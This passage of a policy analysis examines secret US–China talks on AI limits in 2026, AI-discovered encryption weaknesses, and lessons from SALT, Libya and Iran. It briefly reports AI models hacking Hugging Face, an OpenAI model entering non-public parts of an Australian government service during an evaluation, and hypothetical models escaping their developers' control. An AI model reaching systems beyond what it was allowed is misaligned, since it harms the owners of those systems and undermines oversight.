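Foreign governments also differ in how much they could disrupt an agreement. In July 2026 China launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 member countries. One of them, Pakistan, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg reports. Pakistan could embarrass China and the United States but could hardly stop them. Malaysia and Singapore have more power over a limit on AI training, because Chinese companies rent computing power in Southeast Asian data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. A limit that covered only data centres in China and the United States would miss what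 Chinese companies rented elsewhere.

### The disputes of autumn 2026

Several quarrels surrounded the AI talks that autumn, and it is easy to exaggerate how much they mattered.

The September summit set off an argument in the Senate. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, accused Trump of "giving away the store", while the Republican Steve Daines praised the two leaders for working constructively. According to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026), the critics concentrated on farm purchases, rare-earth minerals and China's treatment of dissidents and religious minorities. They said little against the AI talks, whose general subject was public, and there is no sign that the argument affected those talks.

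The dispute over distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, came closer. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, White House officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models this way, and in September the government issued a formal warning. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, listed intellectual property theft and open-source risks among the subjects expected at the September talks. The Center for American Progress worried that distillation and export controls would take up all the time. They may have taken up some of it, but the leaders still agreed that month on a dialogue and an incident channel.

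The administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models but did nothing after American technology companies resisted. Those companies would be just as likely to resist if Washington and Beijing agreed to restrict open-weight models.

The Nvidia affair was more dramatic but affected the talks only indirectly, if at all. In November news broke of Huang's relationship with a Chinese woman who worked for Megaspeed and whom American intelligence suspected of being an agent. Beijing denied it, and Huang later told lawmakers that he did not believe she was a spy (Associated Press, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026). Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board brought him back on 23 November after Trump intervened. The Shenzhen summit took place between those dates. American officials said beforehand that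 Trump would not raise the matter, and a reporter at the welcome banquet saw little sign of tension over it (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026).

The scandal did help produce new chip restrictions, which affected the talks more directly. On 16 November, as Trump set off for Asia, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Overseas data centres would also need American approval to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. Commerce was under pressure after reports that it had ignored smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

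A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman complained that the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides". *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps supplying critical minerals. Commerce presented the rule as a way to stop companies getting around existing restrictions, not as a new one. Because the bargain was unwritten, each government could keep its own view of whether the rule broke it.

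Even so, the summit took place three days later, and Bessent came home and reported a promise on military AI. On 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban would have resumed three days later if China had done nothing. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that Beijing recognised that different American agencies have "different practices" and was being patient, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

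This is roughly what Kydd and Walter would predict. If Beijing blames the agencies for a hostile act, it has less reason to doubt Trump. Their account fits this case only loosely, though, because Trump himself had approved action on chip diversion eleven days before the rule appeared. Xi also had other reasons for patience, including a Party congress in 2027 that gives him an interest in calm relations. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case the next restrictions went further.

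That switch could affect AI safety too. The September dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so it could end if they broke down. An American investigation into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity is due to finish by the end of the year and may lead to new tariffs, which could test the arrangement again.

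### Companies that ask for rules

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 urging the US government to support international efforts to slow the automation of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. On 23 September their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Amodei wanted to begin with promises that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and add verification later.

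Other company heads disagreed, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had hacked that summer. Delangue told the council that safeguards in closed American models had stopped his team from using them to defend itself, so it had used an open model from China. He saw a bigger danger in a few companies and countries controlling AI. Roytburg points out that only a few rich companies could easily meet the rules that Altman and Amodei proposed, so some of their rivals would have a commercial reason to object.

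This split had little visible effect on the autumn talks. The American proposal for reporting incidents resembles what Amodei requested, but Bessent had met the Chinese vice premier earlier that week, so the speech is unlikely to have prompted the proposal. The split would matter much more for a training limit, which could fail if one large company refused to take part.

Companies that support limits in general may still become inside spoilers. Stedman observes that such spoilers comply just enough to look sincere while giving up as little strength as possible. An AI company might stay under a cap on each training run by splitting a large project into several smaller runs.

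Beijing has made the companies' conduct an issue in the talks. Before the September dialogue, China's state broadcaster demanded in a post that the United States first prove that any rules work equally well against American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly done this, citing investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that requires outside audits of frontier models from January 2028. But the federal framework for testing new models is secret, so Beijing cannot see what it requires.

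### What secrecy delays

Secret talks give leaders time to agree on terms before opponents can organise. *The Pros and Cons of Back-Channel Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, calls this protection temporary and warns that critics may react more strongly if they think the process was unfair. The delay helps mostly against people who can only object, because those who have to carry out the agreement can still refuse later, and can also complain that nobody consulted them.

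A leader can weigh these effects separately for each person. Suppose an AI company is 80 per cent likely to cooperate with a limit if it hears early, and 40 per cent likely if it hears at the end. Telling it early raises the chance of a leak from 5 to 20 per cent, and any leak ends the deal. The chance of success is then 64 per cent with early consultation (0.8 × 0.8) and 38 per cent without it (0.95 × 0.4). Early consultation would still be better if the risk of a leak rose to 50 per cent. For a senator whose vote the deal does not need, the same early warning only adds to the risk of a leak.

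These numbers are invented, but they suggest bringing in potential spoilers early when the deal depends on their work and the leaders can give them something they want. A good time would be after both leaders have decided that a limit is worth having but before they set the number, while engineers can still point out that a threshold makes no sense. Greedy spoilers require more care. A leader could ask them how to apply a limit without giving them a say in whether to have one. Consulting a total spoiler would only give it time to prepare.

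### What a company could do with the knowledge

A company that learned of a coming limit could start its largest training run before the limit began. It could also rent data centres in a country outside the agreement, or lobby for a threshold just above its own next model and below a competitor's. Its employees might trade shares illegally, which would be very profitable if a training limit moved chip stocks nearly as much as Huang's return did. If the company disliked the deal, it could tell a friendly legislator about it.

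Keeping the secret could create legal problems even for an honest company. If its shares trade publicly, it may have to tell investors about a limit on its most important product. Companies that slow down together also risk breaking competition law, and Anthropic has asked specifically for a "lawful" way to coordinate. A published government rule would give them some protection, but under a secret one they would struggle to explain to a court why they had all stopped at the same model size.

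Leaders could reduce the temptation by telling every leading company on the same day and counting all training from that day towards the limit, so that nobody gained by rushing. They could also publish the rule within a few weeks of telling the companies. A company could still exploit the news in that time, but it would have much less opportunity than under a limit kept secret for years.

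## What happens when leaders know more about AI risk than the public does?

AI companies use their strongest models internally before they sell them, so their staff are often the first to see a new danger. Officials may hear about it next, and voters much later. Two leaders could therefore agree to restrain AI based on evidence that almost nobody else has seen, and the public would have to judge the agreement without knowing the reason for it.

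### What officials see and voters do not

AI companies hold powerful models they have not released. The models behind the hacking incidents of July 2026 were in internal use, and on 30 November Anthropic published mathematical results that another internal model had found. Outsiders cannot tell how much stronger these unreleased models are than the ones on sale, because each company decides what to report.

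The US government sees some AI models before the public does. In early August the Trump administration introduced a framework for reviewing certain models before release, which it calls voluntary. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the administration has not disclosed the framework's contents, the companies involved or the legal basis. Allen writes for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sued for the documents on 1 September, and complains that officials now choose which companies may release their products. Outsiders cannot check this claim or the administration's claim that the framework is voluntary.

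The lawsuit has produced little. In September the government handed over 132 pages that revealed almost nothing (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In October two Democratic senators asked how far industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). On 30 October the White House's cyber office withheld all 30 records it had found on the subject, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). One of the records is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). The public therefore knows the framework's title and length. The companies taking part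 presumably know what it requires of them, so they are better informed about it than most of Congress.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA, the US intelligence agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other US cybersecurity offices said in a joint statement that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". Cryptography is the mathematics that protects messages, bank logins and much else. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but on the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

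Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed the faster move, and a cryptographer told Newsweek that such a warning was "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The British prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

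Many people confused the warning with the results Anthropic had published two days earlier, which concern the newer, post-quantum methods. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the two were separate and that the undisclosed discovery "is new" and "is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels and would not name the algorithms affected.

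Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects what officials have confirmed and what outsiders have inferred.

| Question | On the record by 4 December | Guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a real discovery? | Yes, American and British officials confirm it | |
| Who found it? | AI companies disclosed it | Which companies, and how much of the work an AI model did |
| What does it affect? | "Some" cryptography in use | Elliptic curves, a common family of encryption methods, and perhaps RSA, another one |
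| Does an attacker need a quantum computer? | Officials have not said | Perhaps not |
| Did the NSA already know? | Officials have not said | Pure speculation |

The guesses come from well-informed people. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an ordinary, non-quantum attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than most people. But the NSA's list of methods to remove is weak evidence. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that none of the methods had been approved for those government networks, and the guidance does not describe any of them as broken. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know more are sworn to secrecy.

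### Leaders can be wrong too

The American agencies reached their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". This is sensible because the companies understand their discoveries best, but officials then partly depend on them to judge how serious the danger is. A company might play down a risk to avoid new rules, or exaggerate it to advertise its model or to win rules that hurt a competitor. A president hears about a risk only after company staff, agency analysts and an adviser have each summarised it for the next person, and probably never sees the evidence.

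Xi would have even less direct access to anything found in an American laboratory. If an American president wanted to persuade him that AI can now break common encryption, the president could show him an example, but that would give China the attack. The president could instead describe the result and wait for Chinese researchers to find something similar, but in the meantime Beijing might suspect a trick to slow China down.

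### Why a hawk can sell a dovish policy

If the evidence persuades both leaders and they agree to limit training, American voters will see their own companies held back by a deal with a government that few of them trust, according to polls. To voters who haven't seen the evidence, the deal will look like a concession to a rival.

The public may more readily accept an international agreement on AI risk if the president who signs it is known for opposing such deals. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) model this effect in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* Nixon had been a fierce anti-communist for decades when he opened relations with China. Menachem Begin, an Israeli prime minister who had long opposed trading land for peace, gave the Sinai back to Egypt.

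*When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1995), a working paper, gives the details of the model. Each voter's ideal policy is c + γ, where c is the voter's lasting taste and γ stands for circumstances that move everyone's ideal in the same direction. The party in power knows γ, but voters do not. The party's ideal is c + ε + γ, where c is the party's own lasting taste and ε stands for shifts in its internal politics that outsiders cannot see. Before an election, the party publicly commits to a policy, and voters try to infer whether circumstances or party politics explain it.

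In this example, higher numbers mean fewer limits on AI. Voters expect a hawkish party to want 10 and a dovish party to want 5. A proposal of 4 would be a move of 6 points for the hawks or 1 point for the doves. If γ and ε vary equally, and each party simply proposes its ideal, voters should attribute half of the move to circumstances, which is 3 points for the hawks or half a point for the doves. The same proposal is therefore much stronger evidence of danger when the hawks make it. In the full model, the party also adjusts its proposal to win votes, which complicates the calculation.

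Cukierman and Tommasi find that moderate policies usually come from the party that has traditionally favored them, while extreme ones are more likely to come from the other party. This reversal occurs only when the policy change is large and rare, requires majority support, and produces results long after the vote. A serious limit on AI training would fit these conditions well.

The same idea applies to signing an agreement. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the public initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the risk from AI is high.

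| Who signs | Chance of signing if the risk is high | Chance of signing if it is not | Public belief in high risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hawk, openly | 80% | 5% | 87% |
| A dove, openly | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Either, in secret | | | 30% |

The hawk's figure is 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 0.87. The dove would probably have signed anyway, so voters learn little from the dove's signature. They can't learn anything from a secret signature, so a hawk who hides the agreement gives up the most persuasive argument for it.

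The hawk can make matters worse by signing in secret while attacking limits in public. If voters take the attacks as proof that the hawk has refused to sign, the probability they assign to a high risk falls to about 8 per cent. If the agreement later leaked, they would be badly prepared for it.

Trump has spoken against international control of AI often enough to count as a hawk on it. But he is much warmer towards Xi and wants trade deals with China, so voters could think he signed for reasons other than danger. If the chance of his signing when the risk is low were 40 per cent instead of 5, his signature would raise voters' belief that the risk is high to only 46 per cent, little more than the dove's would.

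Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, also distinguish disputes that people could resolve if they knew the facts from disputes over values, which a hawk's change of mind about the facts will not settle. Someone who objects on principle to any bargain with the Chinese Communist Party might conclude from a hawk's signature that AI is dangerous and still reject the treaty.

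### The missile gap

A signature also shows voters only what the leader believes, and the leader may be wrong. In the late 1950s, American leaders held many false beliefs about Soviet missiles.

From 1957, official estimates and reports warned that the Soviet Union might have several hundred long-range missiles by 1961, against perhaps a few dozen American ones, but it turned out to have four. The journalist Fred Kaplan and the historians Timothy Naftali and John Prados discussed the episode in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. Khrushchev had chosen to spend less on his armed forces and hid the weakness by boasting. Naftali thinks the boasting backfired because it encouraged the Americans to build more.

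President Dwight Eisenhower denied that there was a missile gap with the Soviet Union but could not explain why without revealing spy planes and satellites that hardly anyone in Congress knew about. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, leaked the most alarming estimates to journalists. When the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, refused to tell senators what was in the latest estimate, Senator Stuart Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12. The next day's New York Times reported that Dulles had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960.

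Eisenhower knew more than the public about Soviet missiles, but his information was also poor. Prados notes that the correct number, four, never appeared in an American intelligence estimate. Satellites only gradually showed how few there were.

Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 officials knew the missile gap was in America's favour. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told reporters so at an informal meeting, which embarrassed the White House. On 21 October Gilpatric made the point officially in a speech. In the excerpts that Time printed, he listed 600 heavy bombers among America's forces and said the country could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. He did not explain how the government knew what the Soviets had, and the Corona spy satellites stayed secret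 until 1995.

Kennedy had read the speech in advance. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric said the administration wanted to warn Moscow over Berlin and to persuade European allies to strengthen their conventional forces. His talks with European defence ministers became easier afterwards.

The speech reassured Americans and their allies, but it seems to have had the opposite effect on Khrushchev. According to Naftali, he told his colleagues that the Americans were now using their strength to frighten others, as he had done, and decided to put pressure on them around the world. Naftali believes this led to the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev had other motives in Cuba, including protecting its government from an American invasion, so the speech was at most one of several causes.

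Naftali also finds it odd that nobody in the administration suggested telling Khrushchev privately, since the Kennedy brothers already had a back channel to him. Khrushchev would still have learned that the Americans had seen through his bluff, but he would have had less need to save face. If Washington had alarming news about AI to publish, it could tell Beijing privately first.

Knowing the truth did not end the American build-up either. The Air Force first asked for several thousand of the new Minuteman missiles, and Gilpatric recalls the administration settled on a thousand. When Kennedy asked McNamara why they needed so many, McNamara gave a political reason, according to Naftali.

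### Soviet pilots over Korea

During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American ones for more than two years, and both governments kept quiet about it. According to Winter-Levy's *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019), American intelligence agencies wrote in late 1951 and early 1952 that a "de facto air war" was under way, with as many as 30,000 Russians involved. H-Diplo | ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020) gives a later estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 over the whole war.

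Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* (2018), the subject of both reviews, explains why Washington helped Moscow hide its pilots. If Americans had learned that Russians were shooting down their airmen, they might have demanded attacks on the Soviet Union, which their government did not want. By hiding the pilots, Moscow also signalled that it meant to keep its part in the war limited. The two governments needed no agreement, because each could see that the other was staying silent.

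Carson tests this explanation on 16 interventions in four wars and finds that it fits both what happened and why in 12 of them. His reviewers admire the book but raise some problems. John Schuessler wonders why a wider war would be so hard to avoid if everyone thought it would be a disaster. Dan Reiter warns that governments which wanted secrecy at the time often destroyed the records too. Winter-Levy asks how people should judge democratic leaders who deceive them for a good reason.

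Secrecy worked in Korea partly because the leaders only needed the public not to demand a bigger war. An AI accident could create the same situation. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese hospital network by mistake, and both governments knew it was a mistake, a few weeks of silence might spare Xi from calls for revenge while engineers repaired the damage.

Hiding evidence can calm a dispute that both leaders want to forget, but it makes a limit on AI training harder to defend. The limit has to last for years, and people are unlikely to keep making sacrifices to avoid a danger that their leaders refuse to describe.

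What the leaders reveal also matters. Gilpatric humiliated Khrushchev by telling him that he was behind. A statement that new models sometimes escape their developers' control would describe a danger to both countries without humiliating either. The encryption discovery is awkward to reveal because it puts everyone who relies on the affected methods at risk, but may also let whoever holds the attack read a rival's messages.

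### Between silence and full release

Leaders can tell the public something about a danger without publishing everything they know.

| Method | What it offers the public | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declassified summary | The government's conclusion and how sure it is | Officials who want the deal write it |
| Independent expert panel | Word from outsiders who have seen the evidence | The government or a company picks the experts |
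| Briefings for legislators | Elected representatives who can vouch for the danger | They leak, or cannot explain what they know |
| Joint scientific statement | A view that experts in both countries share | The scientists may have seen only public evidence |

The December statement on encryption confirmed that there was a problem and indicated roughly how urgent it was, but system owners still could not tell whether their own software was affected. A better summary would at least have told them which kinds of system to replace first. For an AI limit, a useful summary might describe what a model did in a test, how often, and who repeated the test, while leaving out the instructions that produced the result.

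Anthropic handled its own cryptographic results differently. Before publishing, it showed them to the US government and to a group of outside cryptographers, who concluded that the results did not threaten encryption in use. Readers could therefore compare the company's account with an independent one from the start.

An expert panel can partly replace a hawk's signature. Suppose the panel would report a high risk 90 per cent of the time if the risk was high and 20 per cent of the time if it was not. If a dovish president signs an agreement and the panel reports a high risk, belief that the risk is high rises from 30 to 75 per cent in the earlier example. This assumes that the president and the panel make their mistakes independently. If both relied on the same company's demonstration, the panel's report would raise belief much less.

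Experts with access to secrets can also share the insiders' assumptions. In 1959 scientific advisers under Pat Hyland studied Soviet missile technology for the CIA. Prados says the Soviet long-range missile programme had been stalled for more than six months, yet the next official estimate of the threat was no lower.

Briefings work best if they include people who are hard to convince. A senator known for hostility to China who supports the limit after studying the evidence would reassure voters for the same reason a hawkish president would. The senator also has to be free to say publicly that the evidence is serious. Symington's arithmetic shows what can happen when a legislator has only part of the information and an official refuses to explain the rest.

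Joint statements by scientists can reassure voters who fear that only their own side is worried about AI. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Such a statement gives American voters some reason to think that China has its own grounds for wanting a limit, although Chinese scientists have limited freedom to contradict their government. It also cannot reveal a laboratory's latest findings.

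### When telling people is dangerous

Even a short warning can help an attacker. Someone who learns that a common encryption method has a weakness knows it is worth searching for, and can use a strong AI model to do so. Valsorda needed only the NSA's public guidance to make a specific guess about where to look. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, but a foreign intelligence agency has more money and patience.

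Silence also does harm. People who run computer systems cannot fix a fault if they do not know where it is. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and expects it to be expensive and to knock out some important systems. The danger may also grow while officials wait, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

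The right amount to reveal depends on whether defenders can use the information. Engineers can replace a weak encryption method, so officials could keep an attack secret until most important systems are safe and then publish it. There is no equivalent fix for a population that is vulnerable to a new virus, so if a model had designed such a virus, leaders would have good reason never to publish the design. They could still tell the public that the model had designed it and that independent biologists had checked this.

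Disclosure might also speed up the AI race. If Washington announced that an unreleased American model was a major advance, Beijing would learn that such an advance was possible and that China was behind, and might spend more to catch up. But the missile gap grew out of secrecy on both sides, and the United States built a thousand missiles partly in response to a Soviet lead that never existed. A government that knows little about its rival's AI may likewise assume the worst. Leaders can reduce the danger of a faster race by describing what went wrong in a test without revealing how the company made the model so capable.

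Somebody also has to decide when a secret should be revealed. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks the process is tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people from outside the national security agencies to take part in these decisions. The case for outside involvement is at least as strong for the evidence behind an AI agreement, since the officials who hold that evidence may also have negotiated the agreement.

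## How does a private understanding become a working public agreement?

Two leaders who privately agree on the purpose of an AI deal still need rules that engineers, officers and inspectors can follow. American envoys faced the same task in three cases: the first limits on Soviet and American nuclear missiles in 1972, Libya's surrender of its weapons programmes in 2003, and the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015. Each began in secret and ended in a public commitment, but the envoys brought in experts and legislators at different points.

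### The missing submarines

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and soon stalled. The Soviets wanted to deal first with anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. The Americans wanted to limit offensive missiles at the same time. Kissinger and Dobrynin began discussing the question privately in January 1971, and on 20 May the two governments announced a compromise. They would concentrate on an ABM treaty and agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons along with it. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, had learned of the deal the day before.

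The compromise broke the deadlock, but the phrase "certain measures" was very vague. Dobrynin had asked whether the limits had to cover missiles on submarines, and Kissinger had told him that Washington could accept either answer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, however, would not accept leaving them out. The Soviet Union was building missile submarines quickly, so a freeze on land-based missiles alone would have moved the competition to sea. Smith's delegation spent months asking Moscow to include the submarines, and the Soviet negotiators refused. Soviet leaders could compare what Kissinger and Smith were telling them, but for a long time Smith did not know that Kissinger was holding separate talks.

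Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow in April 1972 to get submarines back into the agreement. The final terms allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missiles on 62 modern submarines, and the United States 710 missiles on 44. The Soviets had to scrap older missiles to go above 740. American critics complained that the Soviet ceiling was close to what Moscow would have built anyway.

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles in May 1972. Some terms were poorly defined. Each side could enlarge its missile silos by 10 to 15 per cent, but the negotiators did not specify which dimension. A 15 per cent increase adds 15 per cent to a silo's volume if it applies to depth, 32 per cent (1.15²) if it applies to width, and 52 per cent (1.15³) if it applies to both. SALT II settled this in 1979 by capping the increase in volume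 at 32 per cent.

The Soviet negotiators also refused to define a "heavy" missile, so the Americans issued their own definition, which did not bind Moscow. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced, without breaking any agreed rule. American experts had foreseen this problem but could not fix it. Bringing in experts therefore does not guarantee a good definition, but it does show a government what an agreement leaves undefined.

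The secrecy caused trouble again in June 1974, shortly before Nixon's next trip to Moscow. Senator Henry Jackson alleged that an undisclosed understanding let the Soviet Union have 70 more submarine missiles than the published limit of 950. Kissinger denied it and said that an unpublished clarification from July 1972, which dealt with missiles on old diesel submarines, had closed a loophole. Nixon had also privately assured Brezhnev that the United States did not plan to use its full allowance of 710 submarine missiles. Neither the clarification nor the assurance changed the nuclear balance much, but Congress had approved the Interim Agreement without knowing about them, and Jackson, who already distrusted the Soviet Union, could now ask what else Kissinger had left out.

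The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. A joint commission handled complaints in private, so either government could ask about a suspicious site without making a public accusation. The treaty outlasted six presidents before George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002.

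### Libya's crates

In March 2003, as the United States and Britain prepared to invade Iraq, envoys of the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, told British intelligence that Libya was willing to discuss its weapons programmes. British and American intelligence officers ran the talks, and few people in any of the three governments knew about them. In early October, Western authorities stopped a ship carrying parts to Libya for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. British and American specialists visited Libyan weapons sites later that month and again in December, so they had seen much of what Libya would give up before anyone announced a deal.

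Negotiators met in London on 16 December to settle the wording of Libya's statement, and Libya published it three days later. In January 2004 an American aircraft took about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment to Tennessee, and a ship carried away more than 1,000 tonnes in March. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons checked what Libya had declared.

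Gaddafi kept some chemical weapons hidden until rebels overthrew him in 2011, and the new authorities then declared them. The nuclear part of the deal held up much better, largely because the equipment was in Tennessee, so no later Libyan government could simply reverse the decision.

Gaddafi had wanted an end to sanctions and better relations with the West, and he got both. Then in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped the rebels who killed him. North Korea's government said at the time that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to prepare for an invasion. A country that disarms first has to trust that the other side will still be friendly years later.

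Under an AI agreement, a government could hand over chips, as Libya handed over crates of weapons equipment, and the other side could count them. But a laboratory that surrendered a dangerous model could keep a copy of its weights on a few storage devices, and inspectors would have even more trouble finding those than the chemical shells Gaddafi hid.

### From Muscat to Vienna

Iran had been negotiating with six other powers over its nuclear programme for years when Oman offered to arrange secret talks with the United States. In July 2012 two American officials, Jake Sullivan and Puneet Talwar, flew to Muscat, Oman's capital, to meet Iranian officials. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a larger team there in March 2013 and indicated that the United States might accept some uranium enrichment in Iran under strict limits. President Barack Obama could hardly have suggested this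 publicly before knowing whether Iran would offer anything in return. The talks sped up after Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president that June.

The other powers heard about the channel late. In early November the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, publicly objected to a draft that the Americans and Iranians had partly prepared between themselves, and the ministers went home without a deal. They reached an interim agreement two weeks later, on 24 November, and journalists revealed the Oman channel the same day.

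The secret talks had established that a deal was possible, but working it out took another twenty months of acknowledged negotiation, with large teams of specialists. In February 2015 the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, joined the talks. Both were nuclear scientists and could settle questions about centrifuges directly.

The agreement published in Vienna in July 2015 ran to about 160 pages with its annexes. For fifteen years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below what a bomb needs, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. For ten years, it would use only about 5,000 centrifuges for enrichment. IAEA inspectors could monitor the main sites continuously, and a dispute over access to a suspicious site could last at most 24 days. Some details stayed confidential, including arrangements between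 Iran and the IAEA over past weapons research, which critics called secret side deals.

Congress gave itself the right to review the agreement in May 2015 but never approved it. Majorities in both houses opposed the agreement, and it went ahead only because opponents in the Senate fell two votes short of the 60 they needed to end debate. No Republican senator supported it. In March 2015, 47 of them had written an open letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen".

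Trump withdrew in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

| | SALT I | Libya | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stayed secret | The Kissinger–Dobrynin talks, and until 1974 two understandings on submarine missiles | Nine months of talks | The Oman talks until November 2013, and some arrangements with inspectors |
| When experts came in | At the start, but Kissinger kept them out of the decisive exchanges | Two months before the announcement | In large numbers after the secret phase |
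| When legislators came in | After the signing, when they approved both agreements | They had no vote on the bargain | Shortly before the final text, and majorities opposed it |
| Who checked | Each side's satellites, with a private commission for complaints | American and British teams and two international agencies | The IAEA |
| What preserved or ended it | Broad support kept the ABM Treaty alive until the US withdrawal in 2002 | Shipping the equipment abroad preserved the nuclear part | A new US president withdrew in 2018 |

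### Why publication and inspection did not save the Iran agreement

Inspections address a government's worry that the other side is cheating, but Trump objected mainly to the expiry dates of the agreement's limits and to its failure to cover Iran's missiles and regional allies. In the earlier worked example about tenure and detection, inspectors raise the chance of catching a cheat, but they cannot make a new leader want the agreement.

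Because the terms were public, Iran could show what the United States had abandoned, and everyone could see that Iran was still keeping the deal. The other parties stayed in it. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them as American sanctions drove foreign companies away. But the damage to America's reputation did not stop Trump. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce it into giving up the programme have not yet succeeded.

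The ABM Treaty was also public, and it lasted thirty years. The clearest political difference is that almost the whole Senate had voted for it. Treaty status doesn't protect an agreement permanently, since Bush left the ABM Treaty by giving six months' notice. But a president whose own party voted for an agreement has less reason to campaign against it. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and the ABM Treaty may also have lasted because neither superpower found it very burdensome for most of its life.

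By this measure, an AI agreement signed by Trump might have better prospects than Obama's agreement with Iran. Some Democratic senators have already asked him for one, so the opposition party might help to pass it, as it did for Nixon in 1972. Trump would need to consult them before the text is final.

### Words that need engineers

The SALT negotiators could at least see and measure a missile silo. An AI agreement would depend on terms such as "incident", "training run" and "major military action", whose boundaries are much less clear.

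In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American model did the same to a Chinese health service, would Washington have to tell Beijing?

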